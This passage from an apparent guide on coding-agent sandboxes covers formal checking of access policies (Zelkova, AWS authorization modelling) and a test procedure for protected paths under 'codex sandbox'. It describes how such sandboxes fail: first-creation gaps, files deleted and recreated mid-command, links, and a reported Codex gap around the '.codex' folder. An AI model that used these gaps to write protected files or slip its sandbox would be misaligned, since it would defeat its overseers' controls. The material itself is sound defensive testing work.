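Ana's question is simpler if the policy can't change during the session. A process can't remove its Seatbelt profile, for example, so she doesn't have to track how rights change over a long series of commands. She only has to know whether the fixed rules deny every request they should, including requests for files that don't exist yet.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) answers such questions for its customers' cloud storage with a tool named Zelkova. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, by Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, describes the tool. Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula and gives it to a solver, a program that looks for values that make a formula true.

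In one example, a university policy lets everyone read all files in `cs240/`, except that students can't read the exam answers. For requests to read a file, the formula is:

allow if the file's name begins with `cs240/`, and it is not the case that the user is a student and the file is `cs240/Answer.pdf`

The solver compares this policy with a stricter one that lets students read only the exam and teaching assistants read only the exam and the answers. The first policy allows more, including letting anyone access `cs240/ClassRoster.pdf`, which neither policy mentions. The formula contains no list of existing files, so the result is the same whether or not anyone has uploaded the roster.

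Wildcards make the problem PSPACE-complete, but real policies are usually easy to check. In a sample of one million questions, Zelkova answered 99% within 160 milliseconds. If the solver runs out of time, it returns "unknown", which a cautious administrator should treat as a failed check.

The same method would work for the name rules in Ana's project. Suppose the policy blocks reading names that end in `.env`, and she uses the solver to check whether the agent can read any file whose name *begins* with `.env`. The solver could return `project/.env.local`, even if that file doesn't exist. It can show that a rule covers every matching name, but Ana has to work out which names are dangerous before she can check them.

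Links also complicate proofs about file paths, because several paths on Ana's laptop can lead to the same file, while each AWS resource has one unique name. A solver can handle differences in letter case, as Zelkova does for some conditions, but it can't account for links because the policy doesn't record which ones are on the disk. The proof holds only if the sandbox resolves the path correctly before comparing it with the rules.

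Combining several policies also needs care. Barnett, D'Antoni and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the AWS Authorization Engine*, describe a user in one account who wants to read files in another. The files' policy grants access to the user's account, and the user's own policy grants access to the files. AWS allows the request, although checking the files' policy alone finds no permission for that user.

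Barnett and colleagues therefore model the whole decision and test the model against the software that makes the real ones. The tests found unusual cases that led Amazon to correct its documentation. Coding agents need the same kind of test because the program that writes the sandbox rules can leave one out. Codex apparently left out a rule on macOS when `.codex` was missing, and a proof about the intended policy would have missed that fault.

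### Why a snapshot rule has no such proof

Whether a snapshot rule can be shown to protect a file depends on which files exist at launch. Suppose Ana uses a solver to check whether such a rule protects `project/settings.json` for every possible set of existing files. The solver would return a set without that file as a counterexample. She could add today's list of files and get a proof, but it would apply only to a launch from that exact state, and only if nobody deletes or replaces a protected file while the command runs.

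Placeholders allow a more general proof for fixed paths, but not for a pattern such as `**/*.env`. If a policy allows new files only in declared places, no solver is needed, because the list of those places is enough to determine whether the policy covers future files.

### A test procedure

A team that can't prove its policy correct can still test it in the situations where such rules usually fail. AWS warns that tests of specific requests catch only obvious problems, but the first-creation gap is one of these, since a test run with the file missing reveals it.

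Codex has a command that makes this easy. According to *Codex CLI Security Testing Tools* (2026), `codex sandbox` runs any shell command under the restrictions that apply to the agent's commands, without using the model. The tests are therefore cheap and don't depend on what the agent decides to do. For each protected path, the team can proceed as follows:

1. Make a disposable copy of the project and put the path into one of the four states in the table below.
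2. Inside the sandbox, try to create, overwrite, delete and rename the protected file, and to move another file to its name. For a secret, try to read it.
3. Try things that the policy should allow, such as editing `app.py`, creating `notes.txt` and running `git status`.
4. Check the files from an ordinary terminal, because an error message doesn't prove that nothing changed.
5. Start again with a new copy and the next state.

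| State of the protected path | Problem that the forbidden operations can reveal | Problem that the allowed operations can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Present at launch | The rule blocks overwriting but not deletion or renaming | The agent can't read a file that it needs |
| Missing at launch | First-creation gap | A placeholder confuses git or another program |
| Deleted and recreated from an ordinary terminal while a command runs | The protection disappeared with the old file | The command can no longer work in the rest of the folder |
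| Parent folder missing at launch | The agent can create the folder, or move a prepared one to its name | A placeholder blocks other files that belong in the folder |

The allowed operations are as important as the forbidden ones, because without them a sandbox that refuses everything would pass. The team should also run the forbidden operations once without the sandbox, on another copy, where they should succeed. If they fail there too, the test is faulty. Three protected paths, four states and eight operations (five forbidden and three allowed) make 96 checks, which a script can run on each operating system the team uses.

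OpenAI added a test of this kind when it fixed a gap in Codex that let sandboxed commands create the first `.codex` folder. The test, `sandbox_blocks_first_time_dot_codex_creation`, checks that the sandbox now blocks this. Other tests in the same change check that the policy includes `.codex` even when the folder doesn't exist, that it respects a user's own rule for that path, and that the macOS profile contains the right denials.

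For patterns and creation rules, a team can use Sandhu's idea and test one new resource of each kind. In Ana's database, the team would create a table as each role that may create tables, then try to read each table as the website's role. In her cluster, it would start a pod in a new namespace and another in `shop`. A single test table made from Ana's own account would have missed the tables that the agent creates.

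The team should repeat the tests after every update. For example, a test with `.git` missing would have shown that Codex on Linux stopped blocking that path in April 2026.
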